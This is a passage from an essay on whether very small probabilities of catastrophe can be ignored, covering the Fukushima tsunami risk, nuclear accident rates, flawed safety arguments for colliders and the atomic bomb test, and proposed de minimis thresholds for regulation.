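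The judges had no agreed probability for either the airliner or the black hole. They took the airliner seriously because anyone could describe how the attack would work. This test seems a sensible way to filter out speculation. It is less useful when experts agree on how a disaster could happen but disagree about how often.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was the subject of such a disagreement. When its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), obtained the plant's first licence in 1966, the design allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on a wave recorded at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1 metres. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

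In July 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake researchers warned that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance for any particular stretch at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. Even if only one in ten such earthquakes flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant badly enough to melt the fuel, core damage would occur about once in 5,000 years, twice as often as the American benchmark of once in 10,000 years for all causes combined.

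In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. They presented the figure to senior managers, who decided to ask a civil engineering society for further study before building any defences. TEPCO reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit the plant.

Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's grid supply. The emergency diesel generators started, but about 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded the site to as much as 15 metres above sea level and knocked out most of them, along with the switchgear. Three reactors melted down. This was a common-cause failure, because the same earthquake led to the loss of both the grid supply and the generators.

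### Was the danger foreseeable?

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2002 warning required anyone to act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable to people who had fled the area. It reasoned that a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the actual one, which was larger and came from a different direction. This let the court avoid clearly deciding whether the danger was foreseeable.

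A month later the Tokyo District Court ruled against former TEPCO executives in a shareholder lawsuit. The court considered the 2002 warning credible enough to require action and thought that making the buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster.

In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges, and in June the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' victory. Both courts concluded that the executives did not have enough reason to expect so large a tsunami.

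How strong the warning needed to be depends partly on what the executives should have done in response. The criminal trial court asked whether it was strong enough to require them to shut the plant down. Shutting down a large power station is very expensive, so it takes strong evidence to justify. Moving a generator uphill or fitting watertight doors costs far less, and a 1 in 500 chance per year might well be enough to justify that. The acquittal also means only that the evidence did not support a criminal conviction, not that 5.7 metres was a reasonable design basis.

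### Germany reconsiders

In December 2010 the German parliament extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. After Fukushima it voted 513 to 79 to close eight at once and the rest by the end of 2022. The government's Ethics Commission held that the risks of nuclear power had not changed but that more people now saw them as real (Kersten 2012, *A Farewell to Residual Risk*). The Commission stressed that the accident had happened in a technologically advanced country and had begun with an event the plant was not designed to withstand.

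A tsunami in Japan could justify a higher estimate of the risk in Germany too, because it is evidence of how well operators and regulators choose a design basis, even if it reveals little about the flood risk on a German river. Kersten sees a paradox in declaring reactors too dangerous and then letting some run for another decade. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016) found the phase-out law largely constitutional. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

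### How often do cores melt?

If each of the world's roughly 430 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be an accident about every 23 years on average. Most people count three such accidents at commercial power plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so we would expect two accidents at that rate. Chance alone would produce three or more about 32% of the time.

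The record looks worse if it includes three much less serious accidents in which some fuel melted, one at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. They bring the total to six, and chance would produce that many only about 1.7% of the time. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents also raises the total. Fukushima then counts as three, so the total without the minor cases rises from three to five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. To estimate how often a disaster will occur, it makes more sense to count Fukushima once, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

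Defenders of nuclear power often leave out of the accident record Chernobyl, whose Soviet design Western regulators would not have licensed. That is reasonable for someone estimating the risk of an American reactor, provided they also leave out the operating years of similar Soviet reactors. It is less reasonable to leave out an accident because engineers have since fixed its cause. Engineers try to do that after every accident, so the same argument would eventually exclude every accident.

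Three accidents are too few to show that 1 in 10,000 is wrong, but they are better evidence against lower estimates. If the average risk had been 1 in 50,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would have been under 1%. The absence of accidents since 2011 is also weak evidence, because at 1 in 10,000 the chance of 15 years without one would be slightly better than even.

### Preparing for what the design leaves out

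Regulators deal with accidents outside the design basis mainly through defence in depth, a series of protective layers, each intended to work if the previous ones fail. Germany's Federal Administrative Court described four levels in German practice. The first two keep the plant running normally and deal with minor disturbances, and the third controls accidents in the design basis. The fourth limits the harm from worse accidents, including very rare events such as an aircraft crash. The federal environment ministry regarded the fourth level as required by law, but some state governments considered it optional.

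In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators that could keep the fuel cool if the permanent equipment failed. Plants can also call on spare equipment from two national depots. Nobody has to predict the cause of the failure, because a portable pump is useful whether a flood, a fire or a faulty switch has disabled the permanent ones.

The equipment still has to survive whatever disabled the rest of the plant. Under the rule the NRC adopted in 2019, owners must protect it against natural hazards as severe as those in the plant's design basis. A flood well above that level could therefore destroy the equipment meant for such an emergency, unless the owner had stored it higher than the rule required. The NRC did have plants reassess their flood and earthquake hazards after Fukushima, but it chose to handle the results plant by plant.

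For new reactors, the International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard goes further, requiring that any sequence of events that could lead to an early or large release of radiation be "practically eliminated". Designers can meet this requirement by making the sequence physically impossible or by showing with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

Making an accident physically impossible removes part of the remaining risk. A reactor that contains no water or steam to react with hot metal and produce hydrogen, for example, can't have a hydrogen explosion from that source. Other accidents are only made extremely unlikely, which mostly gives the risk a new name. No containment building could be relied on to withstand a sudden rupture of the main reactor vessel, so designers depend on careful manufacture and regular inspection to make a rupture extremely unlikely, and the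 public still bears the small chance that remains. The term for such accidents, "practically eliminated", is very close to the German courts' "practically excluded", which also describes a risk that has not reached zero.

The new name does shift the burden of proof. The agency's guidance does not let designers rely only on a calculated frequency below some cut-off; they must make the case for each sequence separately. TEPCO's managers postponed new defences in 2008 because they doubted that the 15.7-metre wave was realistic. Under the newer standard, they would have needed high confidence that such a flood was extremely unlikely. That confidence would have been hard to claim while an official estimate of 1 in 500 per year stood, even a disputed one.

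## Can a very small calculated probability be trusted?

When an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the figure is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may rest on a mistaken theory, a model that leaves something out or a mistake in the arithmetic. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show that the chance of such a mistake can matter far more than the calculated figure.

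Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true. The full probability of catastrophe is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

An expert's report gives only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6,

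or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The correction makes little difference to larger probabilities. Here is what the same two guesses do to other calculated figures:

| Calculated probability | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
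| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | About 1 in a million |

The last row comes from a real case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure is no more reassuring than one in a billion unless the argument for it is also much less likely to be wrong.

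A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. But if the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it can be higher by much more.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument could be flawed too. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

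### How often scientific arguments fail

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a guess, but Ord and colleagues offer some evidence for it. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, and researchers who studied it estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, although a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

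These rates don't translate directly into P(not A). Many of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes, which often don't change a paper's conclusion, and physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers. But a long calculation has more steps where an error can occur. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

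Checking the arithmetic can't catch a mistake in the theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. Nobody at the time knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, so a second physicist repeating the calculation would probably have got the same answer.

### Checking the figure against experience

Some small probabilities are easy to check. A lottery company can trust a one-in-14-million calculation partly because it sells millions of tickets every week, so a mistake would soon show up in the number of winners.

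NASA had much less experience to go on with the Space Shuttle. In an appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

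NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in 1.1 million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' had been.

The first accident, the loss of *Challenger* on the programme's 25th flight, should have been enough to change most people's minds. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure and 1% sure of the engineers' figure should then have been about 89% sure that the engineers were right.

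The engineers had no large trials to draw on either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares *Challenger* with the risks of AI, argues that decision-makers often have to use experts' rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

A failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, is far too low to verify by testing. Two papers from 1993 explain why this is a particular problem for software: Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. One aircraft would take 114,000 years to log a billion hours, and even that would not be enough, because a system with three times the permitted failure rate would still have a 5% chance of running that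 long without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate was within the limit, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb for shorter tests is that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000, if engineers know nothing else about it. A year of testing without a failure is therefore some evidence that the program will run for another year, but very little evidence that it will run for a billion hours.

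Engineers might hope to avoid the problem by combining several programs written by different teams and testing each to a more modest standard. But, as with duplicate flight computers, this works only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't establish that either. Aviation regulators largely accept these limits. They judge software by how carefully the manufacturer developed and checked it, and don't ask for a failure rate.

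### Igniting the atmosphere

Nobody can learn from repeated trials when the first failure would end the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb.

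*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), by Wiescher and Langanke, explains that nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the first bomb test in July 1945. A year after the test, Teller and two colleagues wrote up the theoretical case against a bomb igniting the atmosphere. They found that hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it, even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. At very high temperatures the loss fell to about 1.6 times the gain, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. The bombs then planned could not reach such temperatures. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions and found fusion less likely than Teller's report had assumed.

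Compton's well-known figure of "three in a million" comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size would mean about 7,000 expected deaths.

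No known calculation produced that figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent found that Teller's report gave no probability and nothing from which to derive one. The report did say that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work.

Compton may also not have said it. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, however, Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up, and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton did say it, because Compton apparently never corrected the article. This is fairly weak evidence, since people often let mistakes in the press stand. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

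Bethe's tone also changed. In a March 1946 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he called public concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946), but by 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense".

Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. In 1954 its scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts can get a model wrong even when they know the stakes are high. An error that large would have more than overturned a ratio of 1.6. But the atmosphere calculation was safer than this comparison suggests, because Teller's group had deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. A mistake would have mattered only if it was in the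 dangerous direction and large enough to use up the margin those assumptions provided.

### Particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1999, before the Brookhaven laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a small, dense ball. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

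A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years, and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this did not follow, because at that limit the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be about 63%. Even over ten years, the limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and nobody would accept 120 certain deaths.

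Brookhaven's committee first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left a "comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism and said that its theoretical arguments were convincing by themselves. These figures are upper limits, so the true risk may be zero, but *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* explains that evidence from cosmic rays can never show that the risk is zero.

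Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. Even if colliders or cosmic rays usually destroyed planets, the only people able to study the question would live on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, a stricter limit than the original, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the danger is greater.

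The arguments about black holes changed more often. In 1999 the Brookhaven committee dismissed the idea of a collider powerful enough to make them. Two years later physicists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space had extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety study said that any black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed a black hole evaporating, and in 2004 two physicists called it an open question whether they do. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), physicists presented each argument as beyond doubt, then quietly replaced it when someone found a weakness.

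Giddings and Mangano made a stronger case in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), arguing that black holes should evaporate and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have created charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

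If each of these three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in one case in a billion. But all three depend on physicists' understanding of gravity, so a single mistake there could defeat them all, just as overheating in one bay can disable two flight computers. If 1 in 100 of each argument's failures came from such a shared mistake, the chance of all three failing would be about 1 in 100,000.

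Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC needed more analysis. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it would be bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument.

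That is probably the weakest part of their case. Even if a safety argument is flawed, a black hole disaster would still require several unlikely things about physics to be true at once. An estimate well below 0.15% therefore seems reasonable, although it is hard to say how far below.

Kent would demand much more. British policy on radioactive waste limited the risk of an event killing about five people to one in a million per year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a disaster that would kill all six billion people in the world implies a limit of about 10^−15 per year. To meet it, a physicist might need a one-in-a-billion chance that the safety argument was flawed and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was. No single argument could justify that much confidence. Ord and colleagues recommend independent calculations and a separate team that tries to prove the experiment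 dangerous, which would help, but probably not enough to meet Kent's limit.

### When to round down instead

Weak evidence can also be a reason to ignore a tiny probability, Hayley Clatterbuck argues in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors. Clatterbuck distinguishes known chances from numbers that mostly reflect ignorance. Anyone can calculate that a fair coin has about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing heads 30 times in a row. But someone who gives the same probability to a new technology killing everyone in an unforeseen way may have no reason to prefer that number to one in 10 billion, or to zero.

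Clatterbuck compares imprecise evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can't distinguish a board 10.4 centimetres wide from one 10.6 centimetres wide. If the evidence allows any probability from zero to 1 in 900 million, a decision-maker may sometimes treat the probability as zero. The threshold for ignoring risks would then depend on how precise the evidence was, which is less arbitrary than choosing a round number.

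The difficulty is that the same range includes 1 in 900 million. Clatterbuck imagines a missile whose chance of diverting an asteroid heading for Earth lies somewhere in that range. If eight billion lives were at stake, a missile with a chance at the top of the range would save about nine lives in expectation. Clatterbuck concedes that rounding down seems reckless here, because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing a chance to save everybody. In such a case she would use a higher figure.

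Rounding a very small probability down to zero makes more sense when a mistake in either direction could be equally serious. For example, a missile built to deflect asteroids might save everyone, but a terrorist might steal it and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. If we can't tell from the evidence which is more likely, an expected-value calculation only reflects the analyst's guesses.

Ord and colleagues accept a similar point. Critics said their argument would forbid someone from dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

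Allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed therefore matters most when someone has described a specific way for a disaster to happen and the main reassurance is a calculation. The fears about the atmosphere and the colliders are both examples. Rounding the probability down to zero is more reasonable when nobody can describe how the disaster would happen, or when equally uncertain possibilities support the opposite decision.

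Kent accepts that basic physics research at colliders might lead to a discovery that saves a very large number of lives. That possibility is a poor reason to skip a second safety review, because a year's delay would lose little of the benefit, but it would be a better reason to oppose a permanent ban.

Disagreement among experts does not alone justify rounding a small probability down to zero. Experts disputed the estimate of a 1 in 500 chance per year of a major tsunami-generating earthquake off Fukushima, but even a tenth of that figure would have been far too large to treat as zero.

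## Is there a principled place to draw the line?

Anyone who wants to ignore small risks has to say how small, and it is hard to justify choosing one number over another. When the FDA set its cancer standard, it had trouble deciding between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Peterson's 2002 paper considers four places to draw the line: at a fixed number, at the point where nobody could detect the harm, at the natural level of the risk, or at a deliberately vague limit. A much older approach is to look for a risk that sensible people already ignore.

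### Buffon's 56-year-old man

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon tried to find a principled threshold in 1777, in an essay that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man would survive the next 24 hours. Buffon argued that men of that age are experienced and reasonable, and that they don't worry about dying before tomorrow. He concluded that everyone should treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero.

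Buffon applied the same limit to hopes. A man who buys one ticket in a lottery with a single prize and 10,000 blanks has no reason to hope for the prize. If he insisted on buying a ticket every day, Buffon suggested offering him an even bet that he would die before he won.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli approved of Buffon's method but disagreed with his number. He wrote to Buffon in 1762 that some of the men in the tables were already ill and certainly not free of fear. He thought the principle implied a threshold of about 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded that a healthy man's risk was perhaps slightly below 1 in 10,000, but saw little need to go as far as Bernoulli. The Marquis de Condorcet used a similar argument and arrived at 1 in 144,768. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* calls the choice of fraction obviously arbitrary, but allows that people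 might find it useful to work out how much risk their own temperament lets them disregard.

The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, replied that we stay calm about dying today because we don't think about it. He asked whether we would feel at ease if our name were on one of the 10,000 tickets in a public lottery to choose someone to die at once.

Buffon had considered a related objection. A man who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day, as if he might die in the night. Buffon replied that the man does this for the friend's peace of mind. But the friend would need no reassurance if the risk of the man dying overnight really counted as zero.

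Buffon's choice of a single day also makes the risk look small. A 1 in 10,190 chance of dying each day adds up to about 3.5% over a year, and many people who never think about dying today still make a will. Had Buffon used an hour instead, his limit would have been about 1 in 245,000.

Peterson objects to any fixed number because nobody can explain why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. That alone is not a strong reason to reject a fixed number. Driving one mile per hour over the speed limit is hardly more dangerous than driving at the limit, but a limit is still useful. The bigger problem is that the proposed numbers are so far apart. Some writers have treated lifetime risks below 1 in 10,000 as negligible, a limit 100 times looser than 1 in a million, and the usefulness of having a limit doesn't help us choose between the two.

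### Undetectable and natural risks

Under the second proposal, a risk is de minimis if scientists could never establish whether it had caused any harm. Peterson rejects this with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1999), in *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects*. Three substances each raise a person's chance of death by half a percentage point, but the people exposed to them start from different levels of risk. Here is what would happen on average if 1,000 people were exposed to each:

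| Substance | Deaths without exposure | Deaths with exposure | Could anyone detect the extra deaths? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Almost none | 5 | Yes, and identify the victims |
| B | 10 | 15 | Statistically, but not which five |
| C | 100 | 105 | No |

Each substance kills five people, but a regulator who followed this rule could ignore substance C, because chance alone would produce 105 or more deaths in about a third of groups like the third one.

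Detection also depends on how many people are exposed. If 100,000 people were exposed to substance C, it would cause about 500 deaths on top of the usual 10,000. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times, so scientists could detect it, even though the risk to each person would be unchanged.

Adler adds that detectability matters more to courts, which have to establish what caused a death, than to regulators, who are trying to prevent one. Detectability is also a poor guide to the size of a risk. If pollution raises someone's chance of cancer from 2 in 10 to 3 in 10 and the person falls ill, it may be impossible to prove that the pollution was the cause, while a much rarer cause of death might leave an unmistakable trace.

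The physicist Alvin Weinberg and others proposed that a man-made risk is de minimis if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same type. Peterson's counterexample is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, because the risk from it is natural but not negligible. Some man-made risks, such as plane crashes, also have no natural equivalent.

Radiation shows how permissive this rule could be. Seventy years of natural radiation at 0.3 rem a year carries about a 1 in 95 chance of fatal cancer, by the estimate in use when the NRC wrote its 1990 exemption policy. A regulator using the natural benchmark could ignore a factory that added the same dose again for its neighbours, a risk about 10,000 times as large as one in a million. If ten such factories had the same neighbours, those people would receive eleven times the natural dose.

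### A vague limit

Peterson himself thinks the limit exists but is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. In the same way, some risks are clearly de minimis and others clearly *de manifestis*, with no sharp boundary between them. He thinks this vagueness explains why people have never agreed about one in a million, while nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible.

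Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death is negligible only because of the size of the world's population. If all eight billion people alive today faced that risk, the expected number of deaths would be 0.008. In an imaginary world of 10^20 people, it would be 100 million. A much larger risk, 1 in 10,000, to each member of a community of 100 people means only 0.01 expected deaths. They conclude that any limit, vague or precise, has to depend on the context of the decision.

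### Once in a lifetime

The writer Kaj Sotala tried to derive a limit from the reason for using expected value at all. Someone who takes many bets can expect the gains and losses to average out, so it makes sense to judge each bet by its average result. But if a bet is so unlikely to pay off that a person could take it all their life and never win, the average tells them little about what will happen to them. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability p if

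n × p < 1,

where n is the number of choices with that probability that a person will face in a lifetime. Suppose a stranger offers a deal with a 1 in 10^21 chance of an enormous reward. Someone who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and would have only about a 1 in 500 billion chance of ever being paid.

This is less arbitrary than choosing a round number, but Sotala admits that it would rule out seat belts. At the average US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 600,000 miles of driving leads to an expected 0.0066 deaths, far below one. Sotala considers replacing the 1 in the formula with something smaller, such as 0.001, which would no longer rule out seat belts, but could not find an objective way to choose the number. The choice would therefore still be arbitrary.

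Readers of the post found other problems. One described a lottery in which 10,000 people each receive $1, except for a randomly chosen loser who must pay $20,000. Someone who expected only a few such offers would ignore the chance of losing and take the dollar, even though players lose about $1 on average. The organiser would make about $10,000 each time.

Another problem is that the result depends on how people group their risks. If an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases, a person who considers them one at a time could ignore them all. But the chance of getting at least one is about 63%, assuming the diseases are independent.

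The rule also changes abruptly at the limit. For someone who expects to live 80 years, a terrible event that happens every 79.99 years on average could dominate every decision, while one that happens every 80.01 years would be ignored. Another reader replied that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, so concern should fade gradually as events become rarer. This change would remove the jump, but it wouldn't solve the problems with the diseases or the seat belts.

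It is also unclear whose lifetime should count. A single driver will probably never be in a fatal crash, but an agency that sets road safety rules for the whole United States can expect tens of thousands of deaths a year.

### The cost of analysis

A more practical defence is that studying a risk costs money, and for small risks it is seldom worth it. Mumpower (1986) argues in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* that a cutoff helps people avoid wasting effort on trivial risks, and in most cases does some good or at least no harm. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* points out that agencies would probably not regulate many of these risks under any policy, so formally exempting them doesn't change anyone's exposure. A cutoff also makes regulation more predictable for industry.

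Suppose a chemical gives each of 100,000 people a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The expected number of deaths is 0.1. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing the risk is worth $1 million. If a full analysis costs $500,000 and only one in ten such analyses leads to a useful rule, the agency should skip it, because the average benefit is at most $100,000. But if the chemical reaches 340 million people, the expected number of deaths is 340, removing the risk is worth $3.4 billion, and the analysis is cheap by comparison. A cutoff meant to save money should therefore be based on population risk, rather than on individual risk as most regulatory cutoffs are.

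Adler accepts that saving on analysis could justify some cutoffs, but only because officials have limited time and ability. A perfectly rational official, who could analyse everything without spending time or money, would never need one. Suppose a dam failure would kill 1,000 people. If its probability is 1 in 1,000, it adds one expected death, and if its probability is one in a million, it adds 0.001. The number of expected deaths shrinks in proportion to the probability and never drops suddenly to zero.

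Rights-based moral theories do not seem to supply a cutoff either. Adler imagines someone playing Russian roulette with another person for thrills, using a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim, however small the risk was. Driving to work also puts other people at a small risk, but its benefits can justify that risk. On this view, a risk needs some benefit to justify it, however improbable the harm.

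Officials have limited time, but that doesn't determine where the cutoff should be. Flipping a coin would save more time than any cutoff, and ignoring every risk below 1 in 10 would also save a great deal. To find out whether a shortcut is worth using, officials would have to compare its results with those of a full analysis, which is the work the shortcut was supposed to spare them. Adler finds no accepted theory that solves this problem.

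An agency could still get some evidence by sampling. It could pick 50 risks at random from those below its cutoff, analyse them fully and count how many would have been worth regulating. If none were, it could be 95% confident that less than about 6% of all the risks below the cutoff would be worth regulating. This could reveal a cutoff that was much too high, but it would not identify the best one.

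Another possible defence is that a fixed number restrains officials who might otherwise bend a cost-benefit analysis to suit themselves or the industry they regulate. Adler doubts this, because experts often dispute the risk estimates too. It is much easier to check whether a car is going 55 miles per hour than whether a cancer risk is below one in a million.

### A thousand towns

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection applies wherever the cutoff is. Suppose 1,000 towns of 1,000 people are each deciding whether to allow a chemical that would give every resident a one-in-a-million risk of death. In any one town, the expected number of deaths is 0.001, and there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will die. Each town council could reasonably call the risk de minimis.

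Across all the towns, a million people face the risk, and the expected number of deaths is one. The chance of at least one death is about 63%. If every town approved five such chemicals, that chance would be over 99%. Together, the councils would have ignored an almost certain death, and Lundgren and Stefánsson think a sure death can never be de minimis. The country might still accept the death for the sake of the chemicals' benefits, but it would have to weigh the two first.

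The alternative is to judge the risk for the whole country. But then a regulator considering the first chemical would also have to consider people not yet born and the unknown number of other chemicals that later officials might approve. And if officials may choose between the local and the national view, their choice can determine whether a chemical is de minimis.

Comparing costs with expected deaths avoids most of this trouble. Suppose a $5,000 filter would remove one of the chemicals from a town, and preventing a death is worth $10 million. Each town's filter would prevent 0.001 expected deaths, a gain worth $10,000, so each town should buy one. The country as a whole would gain $10 million for $5 million, so it should buy the filters too. With a cutoff, every council ignores the risk and buys no filter, even though everyone would be better off on average with one.

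Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice." They argued that the debate had relied too heavily on probabilities, and also considered approaches to risk that emphasise uncertainty. In reply, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, clarified their argument that problems arise whether the principle is applied locally or globally.

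One way to take account of knowledge is to ignore a small risk only when there is strong evidence that it is small. This would be a sensible safeguard against unreliable estimates, but it would not help the towns. Even if everyone knew that the risk from each chemical was exactly one in a million, five chemicals would almost certainly kill somebody.

Aven and Seif could still be right that the principle is useful in practice, if somebody keeps track of the total risk. Mumpower recommended judging a cutoff by all the risks that would accumulate under it over time, and a regulator could do this without predicting the future exactly. British regulators did something similar when they divided Concorde's permitted risk equally among its possible failures. If the regulator in the example expected to exempt 100 chemicals and wanted no more than 0.1 expected deaths among the million residents, it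 could set the limit for each chemical at one in a billion per person. If 500 chemicals turned up, it would have to tighten the limit or accept up to 0.5 expected deaths. It would also have to estimate and record every risk it exempted, which would use up some of the time the cutoff was meant to save.

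## Can decision theory accommodate ignoring small risks?

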